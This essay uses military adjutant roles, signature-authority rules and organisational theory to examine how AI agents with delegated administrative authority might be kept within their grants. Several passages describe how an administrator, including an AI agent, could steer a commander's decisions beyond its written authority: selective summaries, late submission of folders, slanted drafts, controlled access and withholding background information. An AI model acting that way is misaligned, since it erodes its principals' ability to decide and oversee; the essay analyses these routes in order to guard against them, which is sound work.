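# The military adjutant as a model for AI agents with delegated administrative authority

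## What an adjutant does and how it differs from command

An adjutant is the staff officer who handles a military unit's administration, mainly personnel matters and correspondence, for its commander. The title comes from the Latin for "to help". Adjutants keep rosters, route letters, follow up on late reports and, within limits, sign documents on the commander's behalf, but they do not command the unit.

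Organisations now face a similar choice about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as email, files and databases. A battalion commander or hospital director might want an agent only to keep the duty roster, answer routine letters, remind people of deadlines and file the results. That agent would be an agent administrator, meaning an AI agent with its own identity and post that carries out routine administration but has no right to decide policy. Armies have put people in posts like this for more than two centuries. Could an AI agent hold one on the same terms, and would it stay within them or come to steer decisions that belong to others?

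### Command in US Army rules

The Department of the Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), or Army Regulation 600-20 (AR 600-20), defines command for US soldiers. Command comes with an office and a special assignment, and only eligible members of the armed forces who hold military grade may exercise it. A commander is a commissioned or warrant officer with primary authority over a military organisation, or over a territory that official directives recognise as a command. The April 2026 revision kept this wording from the Department of the Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025).

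Command combines authority and responsibility. Commanders may delegate portions of both to subordinate commanders and staff, but they keep overall responsibility for "everything their command does or fails to do". The commander is therefore still responsible if an adjutant puts the wrong name on a roster.

No civilian except the President may exercise command. The Army can still give a civilian employee "general supervision" of an installation, and the regulation cites Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, as an example. A lieutenant colonel or colonel normally commands a garrison, the organisation that runs housing and other services on a base. A civilian who does the job instead is called a garrison manager and has the same responsibility and authority as the officer would, except for command and authority under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal law.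 Before appointing a manager, the Army has to specify who will hold those two powers.

The rules already separate running a place from commanding it. They withhold named powers from a job and specify in advance who keeps them, and an organisation could do the same for an agent administrator. The Army draws a similar line for foreign officers. With the approval of the President or the Secretary of Defense, an allied officer may direct Army units in operations but may not exercise command over their soldiers.

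When the commander of an ordinary unit dies or is temporarily absent, the senior eligible soldier regularly assigned to it takes command. An adjutant gets no priority, even one who knows the commander's business best. An adjutant who happens to be the senior soldier present takes command because of rank, not because of the administrative post. Even then, a temporary commander may not alter or annul the permanent commander's standing orders without authority from the next higher command, except in urgent cases. An AI agent has no rank, so it could not succeed to command however long it had served in the commander's office.

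### The adjutant's daily work

Headquarters and Service Battalion's *S1 Administration* describes a Marine Corps administrative office whose staff publish duty rosters, prepare replies to inquiries from Congress, manage performance evaluations, process awards, run the casualty assistance programme and keep the correspondence files. Army offices do much the same. Thompson (2026), in *Human Resources and Human Dignity*, describes status reports, evaluations, awards, assignments and letters competing for attention "all day every day", and points out that a soldier's career and livelihood depend on accurate and timely paperwork. Mistakes in this routine work can do real damage, as when a favourable evaluation arrives after the promotion board has met.

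The division of labour between deciding and writing down is old. *TM 12-220*, a US Army technical manual, reproduces regulations of 1812 for the Adjutant General, then the senior administrative officer. He was to put the commanding general's orders into clear form and send them out promptly, divide duty equally among the corps, and give form to correspondence with the Secretary of War. He also received the units' daily and monthly returns and gave the general abstracts of them. The general made the decisions, but he based them on these abstracts, and the officer who wrote them chose what to leave out.

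Army doctrine describes the post in broader terms than a list of tasks would suggest. According to the Department of the Army's *Human Resources Support* (2021), a field manual, the adjutant is "not a separate position or billet" but a second role that the unit's senior personnel officer performs. The manual distinguishes this role from routine duties such as clerical work, scheduling and correspondence, and from ceremonial ones. The person who does those tasks often gets the name of adjutant. The real adjutant, on this account, is the commander's "trusted agent" on sensitive personnel matters, someone who needs access to the commander, hears unfiltered thoughts, works out what the commander actually means, and keeps distractions away. (The Army has since issued a newer manual, FM 4-1, which two soldiers discussed in DVIDS's *The LOGSTAT* (2026), a military audio programme.)

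The 2021 manual poses a problem for anyone who wants an AI agent to be an adjutant "and nothing more". The duties they want to hand over are the ones the manual treats as incidental, and the part it treats as essential is the part that gives an adjutant influence. It is probably best to start by giving the agent only the clerical work and leaving the broader role to a human officer. But the two roles cannot be cleanly separated, because somebody has to judge which letters are routine and which matters are sensitive enough to take to the commander.

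New adjutants face the same difficulty. In RallyPoint's *Can you help with understanding the adjutant role* (2015), a discussion on a forum for service members, Captain Jack Durish told a first lieutenant that the duties came with the appointment. He advised the lieutenant to take initiative, make sure his superior knew what he needed to know, spare him details that would get in the way, and not jump the chain of command unless absolutely necessary. The advice is sensible, though it has no official standing, and it leaves the adjutant to decide which details the superior can do without.

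### Posts that are easy to confuse with the adjutant's

US Army staffs are divided into numbered sections. ARSOF History's *The General Staff System* lists personnel as section 1, intelligence as 2, operations and training as 3, and logistics as 4, with S or G in front depending on the level of the headquarters. "S-1" can mean either the personnel section of a battalion or brigade or the officer who heads it. That officer is usually also the adjutant, a term that describes what the officer does for the commander rather than the office itself. The U.S. Army's *Responsibilities and Duties of Battalion, Brigade, and Division Staff Officers* labels the S1 "personnel and adjutant", and the Adjutant General School's *Adjutants Call* is a handbook for brigade and battalion S1s.

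An adjutant general is much more senior than an adjutant and heads an army's administrative services. In American states, the adjutant general is the chief military officer of the state's National Guard and has powers well beyond administration.

The executive officer, or chief of staff in larger headquarters, supervises the whole staff, including the adjutant. The U.S. Army's *Staff Structure* explains that at battalion and brigade level the executive officer generally does the chief of staff's job. According to Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014), this officer directs staff tasks and coordination, and the commander normally delegates the authority to manage the coordinating and special staff. An AI agent that set priorities for the operations and logistics sections and followed up on their work would be doing an executive officer's job, whatever its title.

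Aides-de-camp look after the general personally. They belong to the personal staff, who work under the commander's immediate control and have direct access to the commander, according to the U.S. Army's *Personal Staff* (2005). In the *Senior Leader Aide Handbook* (2009), aides schedule appointments, coordinate travel and track "suspenses", the military word for deadlines. They may also supervise the general's secretary and driver. Software that manages one executive's calendar and flights resembles an aide more than an adjutant, since an adjutant handles the records and business of the whole unit.

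In French-speaking forces, the similar word *adjudant* refers to a rank, roughly that of a senior non-commissioned officer or warrant officer, and carries no particular administrative post. The adjutant's job also differs between English-speaking armies. British adjutants once ran the organisation, administration and discipline of a whole battalion, a wider job than that of American adjutants.

### What "authority" can mean

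Much of the confusion about these posts arises because "authority" can mean the right to command, the right to decide a particular matter, or the right to sign or process it.

A soldier's request for leave involves command, delegated authority and administrative authority. The commander can use command authority to order the soldier to stay because the unit is about to deploy. An officer to whom the commander has delegated leave approvals can grant or refuse the request, but this delegation gives the officer no command over the unit. The adjutant checks that the soldier has enough days left, records the outcome and sends the notice. This work rests on administrative authority, which is permission to carry out routine business under rules and decisions that someone else has made. It may include signing the notice, which has its own detailed rules.

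Commanders can delegate many decisions but not all of them. Under AR 600-20, the senior commander of an installation may delegate duties to the garrison commander or to other generals. The delegation must be in writing, list the duties and give an end date. It cannot include the power to convene a general court-martial, the highest military trial court. A person can also supervise others without commanding them. Army chaplains direct subordinates' work through delegated authority, but the U.S. Army states in its guidance for them that "the chaplain does not command".

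The regulation also lets staff channels carry reports, information and instructions "not involving variations from command policy and directives". An adjutant can therefore remind every company that evaluations are due on the date the commander set, but moving the date or quietly excusing one company would vary the policy. Many cases fall between these. For example, a reminder that mentions only some evaluations and calls them urgent leaves the policy unchanged but affects what people do first.

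In the personnel manual, the Department of the Army uses "administrative control" to mean authority over organisations in matters of administration and support. This authority comes down from the Secretary of the Army, and an adjutant does not acquire it by handling a unit's paperwork.

### AI agents and their permissions

An AI agent usually runs on a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to generate text. Ordinary software around the model lets it act. The model receives a task, chooses a step such as searching a mailbox, reads the result, and repeats this process until it finishes or someone stops it. The agent works for a principal, the person or office whose business it is doing. It acts through accounts, and whoever runs the computer systems decides what each account can read, change or send. The agent's permission scope is the set of actions, records and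 recipients that a grant covers.

Permissions are a stronger barrier than instructions. A commander can tell an agent in writing not to approve leave, but the agent may misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. If the agent's account cannot approve leave in the leave system, the attempt fails however the agent interpreted its instructions. But permissions apply to operations and mostly do not depend on what a message means. The same "send" permission lets an agent report a decision the commander has made or announce one that nobody has made. Separating the right to process from the right to decide is therefore easy in a database with an approval button but hard in an email account.

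Some Army leaders already want more from these systems than processing. AGCRA's *Potomac Chapter Hosts Senior Army G-1 Leaders for HR Leadership Development Session*, a report from the association of the Army's personnel branch, describes a meeting where two senior personnel leaders urged their field to embrace AI, including large language models, to make better and faster decisions and to advise commanders. An agent that recommends an officer for a post may strongly influence who gets it, even without the authority to decide.

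### Command influence

Command influence here means the power to shape a commander's decisions or subordinates' actions beyond what the commander has granted. It differs from unlawful command influence, an offence in US military law that concerns military justice. Article 37 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice forbids, among other things, attempts to coerce a court-martial or to influence its action by unauthorised means, and the typical worry is that a commander will put pressure on the court. With an adjutant or an agent administrator, the worry is that someone who holds no command will gain power over the person who does. This may happen without any offence or bad intention.

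The test for an agent administrator is therefore whether its influence over decisions grows while its written authority stays the same. For example, a delegation letter, which sets out what a subordinate may sign or do, might allow an agent to prepare leave requests for the commander. In January the commander reads every request, but by June reads only the agent's one-line summaries and approves whatever it recommends. The letter has not changed and the commander still has the formal right to decide, but effective control over the outcome, which economists call real authority, has largely moved to the agent.

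This kind of growth is not always a fault. The commander may have found the summaries reliable and chosen to spend the time elsewhere, in which case the commander should rewrite the letter to describe what the agent now does. Because the test compares a later state with an earlier one, it will miss an administrator who had too much influence from the first day. Finding that problem requires reading the original grant of authority and asking what it would let a capable administrator do.

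## The rules for signing in the commander's name

Signature authority is permission to sign official correspondence for another person, who remains responsible for it. Adjutants need it because a commander who signed every leave notice and records request would have little time for anything else. But people who receive a letter in the commander's name tend to act on it without asking who wrote it or whether the commander knows of it. The US military services therefore control who may sign and require signers to show on the letter whose authority it carries.

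### Who may sign for an Army commander

Army Regulation 25-50 (AR 25-50), *Preparing and Managing Correspondence*, contains the Army's rules. Under paragraph 6-1, a commander who lets other people sign delegates "authority, not responsibility or decision authority". For example, a commander may let the adjutant write, sign and send the letters that tell soldiers their next assignments. The commander, or someone separately given that power, still chooses the assignments, and the commander remains responsible for any mistake in the letters.

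The commander normally grants signature authority in writing and can withdraw it at any time. A new commander reviews the previous commander's grants.

Principal staff officers, who head the main staff sections, are an exception and need no written grant to sign correspondence that belongs to their normal duties. A battalion's S-1 is one of these officers and is usually also the adjutant, so an Army adjutant may sign much personnel correspondence without a delegation letter. This works because officers learn what an S-1 normally does from training and from their predecessors, and because a colleague who sees an odd letter will probably ask about it. An AI agent in the same office would have no normal duties until somebody wrote them down, so an organisation that copied the Army's rules for an agent should probably leave this exception out.

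### When a letter needs an authority line

An authority line is the wording above a signature that shows for whom the signer acts. Paragraph 6-2 of AR 25-50 covers when to use one. Commanders who sign their own letters need no authority line. Staff officers need one when a letter expresses the commander's will, as a policy does, or a tasking, which directs a subordinate unit to do a particular job. On a letter of this kind, an adjutant's signature block would look like this:

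```
FOR THE COMMANDER:

                         MARY T. ELLIS
                         CPT, AG
                         Adjutant
```

"CPT" stands for captain and "AG" for the Adjutant General's Corps, the Army's personnel branch. When Captain Ellis writes about her own section's routine business, she signs with the same name and title but leaves out the top line. The company receiving the letter can then see that it comes from the personnel office and is not an order from the commander.

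Paragraph 1-10c bars "FOR THE COMMANDER" from correspondence in technical channels, the direct links between specialists at different headquarters. For example, a brigade's personnel section might ask a battalion's personnel section to correct a code in a soldier's record. If the request carried that authority line, it would look like an order from the brigade commander, and the battalion would probably put it ahead of other work. Under the rule, a brigade captain who wants faster answers has to persuade the battalion or ask the commander to issue an order. The rule is consistent with AR 600-20, which bars using staff channels to vary the commander's policy.

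### "By direction" in the Navy and Marine Corps

The Navy and Marine Corps share SECNAV M-5216.5, the *Department of the Navy Correspondence Manual*. The current version (Navy, 2018) removed chapter 12 and a few related pages but did not change the signature rules in chapter 2.

Under those rules, a commander delegates signature authority in a letter that the commander signs. The subordinate then signs correspondence with the words "By direction" below the name. Semper Admin Portal's *Signing Authority and By Direction*, an online guide for Marine Corps administrators, gives this model:

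```
J. Q. ACTION
By direction
```

According to the guide, the delegation letter states the subjects it covers, the signer's minimum grade, and any exclusions, such as adverse personnel actions. Before a letter goes out, staff check its subject against the delegation letter on file. If the delegation does not cover the subject, the letter goes to another signer or to the commander. Staff record the delegation they relied on in the "chop sheet", the form that accompanies a draft through its reviews, and keep the delegation file for ten years.

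Because the S-1 chief holds the file and the adjutant signs, someone other than the signer can check the limits. But the chief normally works for the adjutant and may find it hard to refuse a letter the adjutant wants to send, which weakens the check.

Marine Corps Order 5216.20B (Marine Corps, 2016) supplements the Navy manual with further rules, many of which apply only to Marine Corps headquarters. "By direction" signers at headquarters may deal only with subjects in their own area of responsibility, and only where "good judgment" suggests that nobody higher needs to sign. They may pass the authority on to officers and civilians in their organisations, but only in writing that lists the posts concerned. A person without written authority may not sign "for" someone who has it. Without this rule, a clerk could sign for an absent adjutant who was in turn signing for the commander.

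Headquarters staff review these onward delegations every year by 15 September. They must recertify each one or reissue it in writing, or it ends. Because somebody has to renew each grant, one that nobody can still justify will end even if the commander, who can withdraw it at any time, never does.

The phrase "good judgment" leaves the signer to decide which letters are too important to sign. Another grant in the same order is much narrower. The head of the branch that keeps Marines' personnel records may sign replies to members of Congress on a short list of matters, including last-known addresses, statements of service, and certified copies of the reports issued when a Marine leaves the service. Each of these replies reports something already in a file. This grant is a better pattern for an agent administrator than one covering all "routine" correspondence, because the signer can fairly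 easily tell whether a letter is on the list.

### "Acting" and temporary command

An officer who signs "By direction" is using authority the commander has delegated for certain letters. Under the Navy manual, the senior officer who temporarily succeeds to command during the commander's official absence instead adds "Acting" below the signature block.

The difference between an acting commander and a "By direction" signer has legal consequences. In *United States v. Myrick*, the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals rejected an argument that service regulations had removed or limited a temporary successor's power to convene courts-martial. An acting commander of a Marine unit can therefore hold the statutory powers of the office, including the power to send someone to trial. A "By direction" signer gets no such power, however many letters the delegation covers.

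An adjutant who looks after the office for two weeks while the commander is away should still sign "By direction", unless the adjutant has also succeeded to command. The Semper Admin guide lists using "Acting" without a succession as a common mistake. The mistake is understandable, because the adjutant may be the person everyone calls while the commander is away.

### A real grant of signature authority

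Navy Reserve Forces Command's *By Direction Authority*, issued in Norfolk, Virginia, on 24 January 2024, lets staff sign for the commander on routine letters and official emails within the Department of Defense. An enclosure to the instruction lists nineteen posts whose holders may sign, including the flag secretary (the admiral's senior administrative aide), the force chaplain, the general counsel, the public affairs officer, and the deputy chiefs of staff for personnel, operations and logistics.

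Each person in one of these posts also needs a designation letter to sign "By direction". The list of posts shows which jobs normally carry the authority, and having to issue a letter makes the commander consider the person in the job. Nobody else attached to the command may sign "By direction" unless the commander expressly authorises it in writing.

The instruction reserves four kinds of correspondence for the commander's own signature:

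- letters that establish policy
- letters to higher authority that relate to the command's mission or change it
- letters about certain aspects of military justice
- letters that the commander must sign because of a law or directive

Under the instruction's procedure, the office that writes a letter sends the finished version to Command Services, the headquarters' administrative section, which reviews it, gives it a serial number and date, and returns it for signature. The writer then sends back a copy of the signed letter for the command's files. This makes it easier to notice a letter that has no number, or a number that has no signed copy on file. One weakness is that the head of Command Services is also on the list of signers, so that section's own letters appear to get no outside review.

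There are other categories besides the Navy Reserve's four. At Marine Corps headquarters, the Commandant, who heads the service, personally signs letters of condolence to the families of Marines who have died. These letters set no policy and may follow a standard form. Presumably the Commandant signs them because the family should hear from the person in charge. A test based only on whether a letter contains an important decision would miss these letters, so an organisation that lets an agent answer "routine" mail should check which of its own letters are similar.

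Semper Admin Portal's entry on the Marine Corps postal rules describes another document that nobody may sign "By direction". The current commander must designate in writing who may receive and open official mail, and mail clerks are not eligible. If an adjutant could sign this designation, the administrative office could widen its own access to the commander's mail. Any system of delegated authority needs a rule like this, because a delegate who can sign grants of authority can also extend them.

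### Whether delegations lapse when the commander leaves

Marine administrators often learn that every "By direction" letter ends when the commander who issued it gives up command. Semper Admin Portal's *MCO 5216.20B*, a summary of the Marine Corps order, states that delegations "die with the commander" and that the new commander has to reissue each letter. The portal's *Day 0 to 7 First Week Actions*, a checklist for new commanders, adds that any action signed under an old letter is "voidable".

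The order does not support this, because its section on signature authority, as issued in 2016, has no rule that delegations lapse at a change of command. It requires the yearly review at headquarters and requires staff to report when a different person takes over a post that may use the Commandant's signature stamp. The latest amendment, the Marine Corps' *MCO 5216.20B W/ADMIN CH-4* (2025), updates only the list of officials who may release service-wide administrative messages. The portal is also inconsistent, since its page on signing authority describes renewal at a change of command as "local practice".

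The checklist's timetable also makes a strict rule look unlikely. It has the new commander take over on day 0 and reissue the letters on day 2 or 3. If the old letters had lost all force, nobody could sign "By direction" in between, and the unit's routine correspondence would stop. Reissuing the letters is probably a widespread and sensible practice that the portal presents as a rule. Another order or a local instruction may still make it binding in some units.

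Letting grants lapse when the commander changes has a clear advantage over a review like the Army's. If a new commander forgets to review a grant, it continues, and a subordinate may go on signing letters for someone who has never considered whether to allow it. If the grant lapses, forgetting to renew it causes a delay that people notice within days. Renewing grants adds some paperwork to a busy week, but that seems worthwhile for an AI agent, which could easily stay in its post through several changes of director.

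### How the services treat letters that set policy

The two systems differ most on policy. Under AR 25-50, authorised staff may sign policy letters and taskings that express the commander's will, as long as the authority line shows whom they are signing for. The Navy manual requires the commander to personally sign letters that establish policy.

Neither the Army nor the Navy lets an adjutant make policy. Both distinguish signing a document from deciding what it says. The Army lets the adjutant do the signing, but for policy letters the Navy requires whoever decides the policy to sign as well.

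An outsider can find a violation more easily under the Navy's rule than under the Army's. If a Navy letter sets a new policy over the words "By direction", an inspector can tell from the letter alone that it breaks the rule. An Army policy letter marked "FOR THE COMMANDER" may be proper, so the inspector has to look for evidence that the commander made the decision before the adjutant signed, such as an email, an initialled draft or somebody's recollection. If the commander agreed to the policy in a corridor, there may be no evidence.

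The Army's approach is practical when a commander in the field decides something by radio and wants the policy to reach every company the same day. A personal signature is also an imperfect check, because commanders sign some things without reading them carefully. But having to sign a letter at least gives a commander a chance to notice a policy that nobody discussed, and the Army's rules do not guarantee that chance.

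The Navy's rule works only if people can recognise policy, and it is applied less strictly at the top of a large organisation. At Marine Corps headquarters, "By direction" authority does not cover correspondence that introduces or changes policy, or that rejects a general officer's recommendation. But the Commandant's deputy and the director of the headquarters staff may also sign changes to policy, and certain senior officials may sign directives on matters solely within their own departments. That is probably why Order 5216.20B, which applies to the whole Marine Corps, carries the name of A. A. Washington and the words "By direction".

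A Marine Corps MARADMIN, an administrative message to all Marines, may announce a policy change that has appeared elsewhere, but it may not be the main source of the change. Its last paragraph must name the person who authorised its release. A reader who doubts the message can look up the policy and knows whom to ask. An organisation could apply the same rules to an agent's announcements.

### Three letters under both systems

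Suppose the adjutant of an Army or Marine Corps battalion has to send a leave confirmation, a tasking and a new duty policy on the same morning.

A sergeant has asked for ten days' leave, the officer who approves leave has agreed, and the adjutant needs to confirm the dates. In the Army, the adjutant signs the confirmation with name and title. It needs no authority line or delegation letter because it is normal personnel business and reports someone else's decision. In the Marine Corps, the adjutant checks that the delegation letter covers leave correspondence and signs "By direction".

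Next, the commander wants Company B to provide six people for a military funeral on Friday. In the Army, the tasking letter directs a subordinate unit and expresses the commander's will, so it needs "FOR THE COMMANDER" above the adjutant's signature. If taskings fall outside the adjutant's normal duties, the adjutant also needs written authority to sign the letter. In the Marine Corps, a routine tasking to a subordinate unit does not establish policy or fall into the other reserved categories, so the adjutant can sign it "By direction" if the delegation letter allows.

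The tasking shows how much these rules rely on trust. If the commander asked only for six people, and the adjutant picked Company B because its first sergeant never complains, the adjutant made a decision that belonged to someone else. The letter would still look correct in either service, and Company B would have no reason to question it. If this happened every month, Company B would handle most of the battalion's funeral duty without anyone having decided that it should.

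The last letter sets a new rule for overnight duty. From next month, nobody will stand duty more than twice a month, and everyone will have the day off after a night on duty. In the Army, an authorised staff officer may sign the letter "FOR THE COMMANDER" once the commander has made the decision. In the Marine battalion, the commander has to sign it. The adjutant can still draft the letter, suggest the limit of two nights, and distribute the signed copy to the companies.

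Letters do not always fit neatly into these categories. The adjutant might add a sentence to the sergeant's leave confirmation: "Future requests must reach this office thirty days in advance." If the commander has already set that deadline, the sentence is a reminder. If not, the adjutant has created a policy inside a routine letter, and a reviewer who checked only the subject line would miss it. The reviewer has to read the whole letter and know the existing policy.

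### Auto-pens, stamps and signature software

Armed forces already use machines to sign documents. An auto-pen reproduces a person's signature with a real pen, and a rubber stamp or computer program can do much the same. AR 25-50 treats the result as a facsimile signature and makes an individual answerable for every use of it, rather than the machine or the office as a whole.

The Commandant of the Marine Corps signs letters that specify which posts may use the Commandant's signature stamp and for what purpose. The administrative office records each user's name and keeps a sample of their initials. A stamped signature becomes official when the user initials it, so anyone who later questions a stamped letter can find out who stamped it. Users lock the stamp away when they are not using it. Headquarters also has signature machines that need an electronic chip to run, and staff must secure the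 chip whenever a machine is idle.

Navy Reserve Forces Command similarly lets only the flag secretary use the software that produces the commander's signature, with approval from the commander, the executive director or the chief of staff. Command Services reviews these letters before giving them a number and date, as it does with other official letters. At least two offices therefore handle a letter before it goes out with a signature the commander did not write.

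The auto-pen rules are the closest existing rules for an AI agent that signs letters, but an auto-pen only applies the signature. People write the text, decide who should receive it and put the paper under the pen. An agent could do all of this and sign the letter too. To keep to the auto-pen rule, an organisation would have to name a person who answers for each letter the agent signs, and give that person enough time to read them. This is realistic for twenty letters a day. At five hundred, the person would probably start initialling letters without reading them, and the organisation would have to reduce the number or restrict the agent to letters in which a mistake is easy to correct.

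## How administrators gain influence without holding command

An adjutant can obey every signature rule and still greatly influence what the commander decides. The rules cover what goes out in the commander's name, but do little to control what information comes in, who brings it, or how much of it the commander has time to read.

### Routes to influence in an ordinary office

Most of this influence comes from everyday work. Suppose a battalion commander has one place on a sought-after course and four captains who want it. The adjutant summarizes their personnel files on a single page, and the commander chooses from that page. Every line on it is true, but the adjutant mentions that one captain handed in an equipment report late and omits that another did the same a year earlier. Any summary leaves things out, and the commander cannot see what is missing without opening the files.

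An adjutant can also influence decisions through the order and timing of business. Suppose a request for a training area has to reach the range office by nine on Friday morning. If the adjutant brings it in on Tuesday, the commander can ask the operations officer whether another week would suit the companies better. If it arrives at half past five on Thursday, the commander can only sign it or lose the area. An adjutant who likes the planned week can put the folder low in the pile instead of arguing for it. An adjutant who dislikes a proposal can hold it back for "more information" until the deadline has passed.

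Adjutants also gain influence by drafting the commander's replies. Suppose a sergeant asks to move to a base near a sick parent, and the adjutant passes on the request with a polite refusal already typed. The commander can refuse with one signature, but approving the move means asking for a new letter and perhaps explaining why. If the adjutant had typed an approval, the same small difference in effort would have helped the sergeant. When a commander gets through forty letters in an evening, the adjutant's drafts probably determine the outcome in a good number of close cases.

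Adjutants also influence subordinates directly when they pass on tasks in the commander's name. Suppose a colonel remarks that it would be useful to know how many soldiers still need dental checks. The adjutant phones the companies and tells them that the colonel wants the numbers by noon, and four first sergeants stop what they are doing. An authority line on a letter would record the adjutant's claim to speak for the colonel, but a phone call leaves no such record, and few first sergeants will call the colonel to check who set the deadline.

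Whoever keeps the personnel records has a say in people's careers. In *Letter from Fred C. Ainsworth to Robert Shaw Oliver* (1907), Ainsworth, then the US Army's adjutant general, reported to the Assistant Secretary of War on one man's service. Nobody could find a report that the man's general had written, but several people had vouched for the man's effectiveness. Ainsworth included both facts. If he had mentioned only the missing report, everything he wrote would still have been true, but the man would have looked much worse.

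An adjutant also gains influence by controlling who sees the colonel and when. For example, a company commander wants ten minutes with the colonel about a broken boiler in the barracks, and the adjutant offers Thursday. Another officer, who wants to complain about the same company, gets in on Monday. By Thursday the colonel has believed that officer's complaint for three days. People soon learn that the adjutant controls access and try to stay on good terms, which brings the adjutant favours and news from all over the unit.

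Finally, administrators gain influence by remembering what happened before their commander arrived. Suppose a new commander proposes moving night firing from Tuesday to Thursday. The chief clerk, who has been in the office for nine years, explains that an earlier commander promised the town quiet Thursdays. The clerk may well be right, but there is no written record and no other witness, so the commander cannot check and drops the idea. Commanders usually move on after a couple of years, while a clerk or civilian secretary may stay for decades, so this kind of influence goes to whoever has stayed longest, whatever their rank.

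A commander cannot entirely close these routes to influence, because each is also part of the help an adjutant provides. A commander who read every file, met every visitor and drafted every letter would not need an adjutant.

### Weber on what officials know

In the chapter "Bureaucracy" of *Economy and Society* (published in English in 1968), the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation of why officials gain power over the people they serve. He wrote that the political master is always in the position of a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is an elected president, a parliament, the voters or an absolute monarch.

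Weber added that officials try to increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. Some secrecy has a practical reason, as in diplomacy or military planning. But he saw the "office secret" spread far beyond those fields, and thought officials preferred a badly informed parliament because it had less power over them. His best example is Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, whose officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom because they saw them as an amateur's passing ideas.

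Weber argued that an absolute monarch is in one respect weaker than a constitutional one, because he depends on his officials alone for information, while a constitutional king also hears public criticism of them and can use it to check what they tell him. A battalion commander who learns everything from the adjutant is in the absolute monarch's position. A commander who also eats with the companies and talks to the first sergeants has another source, and will sometimes notice that the adjutant's paperwork leaves something out.

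Rulers also learned to set experts against each other by forming councils in which several specialists gave written opinions on the same matter before the ruler decided. A commander who asks the operations and logistics officers to comment on the adjutant's proposal uses the same method. The method is slow, and Weber observed that such councils disappeared when rulers came to value quick, unified decisions more than thorough preparation.

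Weber argued that being indispensable does not by itself make officials powerful. If it did, slaves would have ruled the economies that depended on them. Most officials handle a small part of the work and cannot start or stop the whole. A monarch can also replace an uncooperative official with one of the many people hoping for promotion, unless the official has private wealth or powerful friends. An adjutant's knowledge therefore brings influence mainly where the commander cannot get it elsewhere and cannot easily replace the adjutant.

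### Mechanic on the power of people near the bottom

Weber's experts had trained and passed examinations. In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations*, David Mechanic (1962) looked at people who often had done neither, including secretaries, hospital attendants and even prison inmates. He traced their power to access to, and control over, persons, information and "instrumentalities", meaning resources such as equipment and money that others need for their work. An adjutant has some of all three. The diary gives control over persons, the files give control over information, and the forms and official stamp are instrumentalities that a first sergeant needs to get an award approved.

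Mechanic's further causes include how long someone has been in the organisation, how central their position is, how easy they are to replace, and whether the organisation has two power structures. Personal qualities such as skill, effort, interest and willingness to use power also contribute. For example, a commander who finds the awards system tedious will happily leave it to an adjutant who has made the effort to learn it. A year later, the adjutant may in practice be deciding which recommendations go forward.

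Mechanic's argument matters for any plan to keep an administrator harmless by allowing only clerical work. The people he described had little formal authority, and gained power from their position in the organization and from what they handled. Taking away an administrator's right to decide leaves these sources of power in place. But his paper explores causes without measuring them, so it can't be used to estimate how much influence a secretary with a given set of files will have.

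### Aghion and Tirole's formula

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a small mathematical model to quantify at least part of how administrators gain influence without command. It examines when a superior who keeps the formal right to decide will lose real authority to a better-informed subordinate.

Applied to a commander and an assistant, the model has them choose among at least three options that look alike at first. Both study the matter, and the commander masters it with probability E and the assistant with probability e. An assistant who has mastered it recommends their own preferred option.

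If the commander has mastered the matter, the commander picks the option that suits the commander best, whatever the assistant recommended. If only the assistant has mastered it, the commander approves the recommendation, since choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither has, they do nothing. So the assistant's choice prevails only when the commander has failed to master the matter and the assistant has succeeded:

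```
probability that the assistant's choice prevails = (1 - E) × e
```

Here are two offices with invented numbers:

| | E | e | Commander's own choice | Assistant's choice | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander with time to study | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Overloaded commander, practised assistant | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.045 |

The assistant's choice prevails in 28 out of 100 matters in the first office and in about 86 in the second. Nobody has changed the delegation letter, and the second commander can still overrule any recommendation. The difference is that the second commander knows less about the matters that come up and the second assistant knows more.

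The formal right to decide makes a difference only when the commander and the assistant have both mastered the matter, because only then can the commander knowingly overrule an assistant who wants something else. The probability that both have mastered it is E × e, which is 0.42 in the first office and 0.095 in the second. If the second commander gave up the right to decide and both people's levels of knowledge stayed the same, the outcome would change in fewer than one matter in ten.

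#### Why the numbers tend to drift

E and e depend on how much work each person chooses to do, and each person's choice affects the other's. Aghion and Tirole use B for the value to the superior of the best option, and α, a number above 0 and up to 1, for the share of that value the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite. A high α means that the two want much the same thing. The superior's marginal gain from a higher chance of mastering the matter is (1 − αe)B.

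If α is 0.9, the commander's gain from studying a matter is 0.37B when the assistant masters 70% of matters, but only 0.145B when the assistant masters 95%. A good and trusted assistant therefore gives the commander much less reason to open the file. The assistant's gain from studying is (1 − E)b, where b is the value of the assistant's favourite option, and it rises as the commander reads less. The assistant then has more reason to study, which in turn gives the commander less reason to read. The commander who stops reading leave requests between January and June may be responding sensibly to an assistant who has become good at the job.

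Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give a subordinate more real authority. An overloaded superior has less time for each matter, and an urgent matter leaves everyone less time. A superior may also want a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, because constant interference discourages subordinates from doing the work. Clear performance measures can also shift control to the subordinate, as can having several superiors, whom the subordinate may be able to play off against each other.

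Aghion and Tirole's discussion of urgency applies to the folder that arrives on Thursday evening. A subordinate whose proposal the superior would dislike may gain by submitting it late, when the superior has less time to examine it. A superior who understands this should look harder at late proposals. Their paper leaves the full analysis of this contest for later work.

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" also derives a version of Weber's office secret. In its basic model, b is the subordinate's benefit from their preferred option, e is the probability that the subordinate learns enough to identify that option, and β is the share of b the subordinate can expect if the superior makes the choice. The subordinate gains from helping the superior learn about a matter only if β is greater than e. An assistant who masters 95% of matters therefore has a reason to withhold useful background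 information unless the two people's interests are almost identical. This conclusion follows from incentives alone, and a conscientious adjutant may brief the commander anyway.

#### When the shift helps the commander

Losing real authority can be a good bargain. Before subtracting the cost of the commander's time, the commander's expected result is:

```
E × B + (1 - E) × e × α × B
```

When α is 0.9, the value is about 0.85B in the first office and 0.87B in the second, so the overloaded commander does slightly better and also saves the time. When α is 0.5, the values are 0.74B and about 0.53B, so the same shift reduces the value to the commander by more than a quarter. The two offices have equal value when α is about 0.87.

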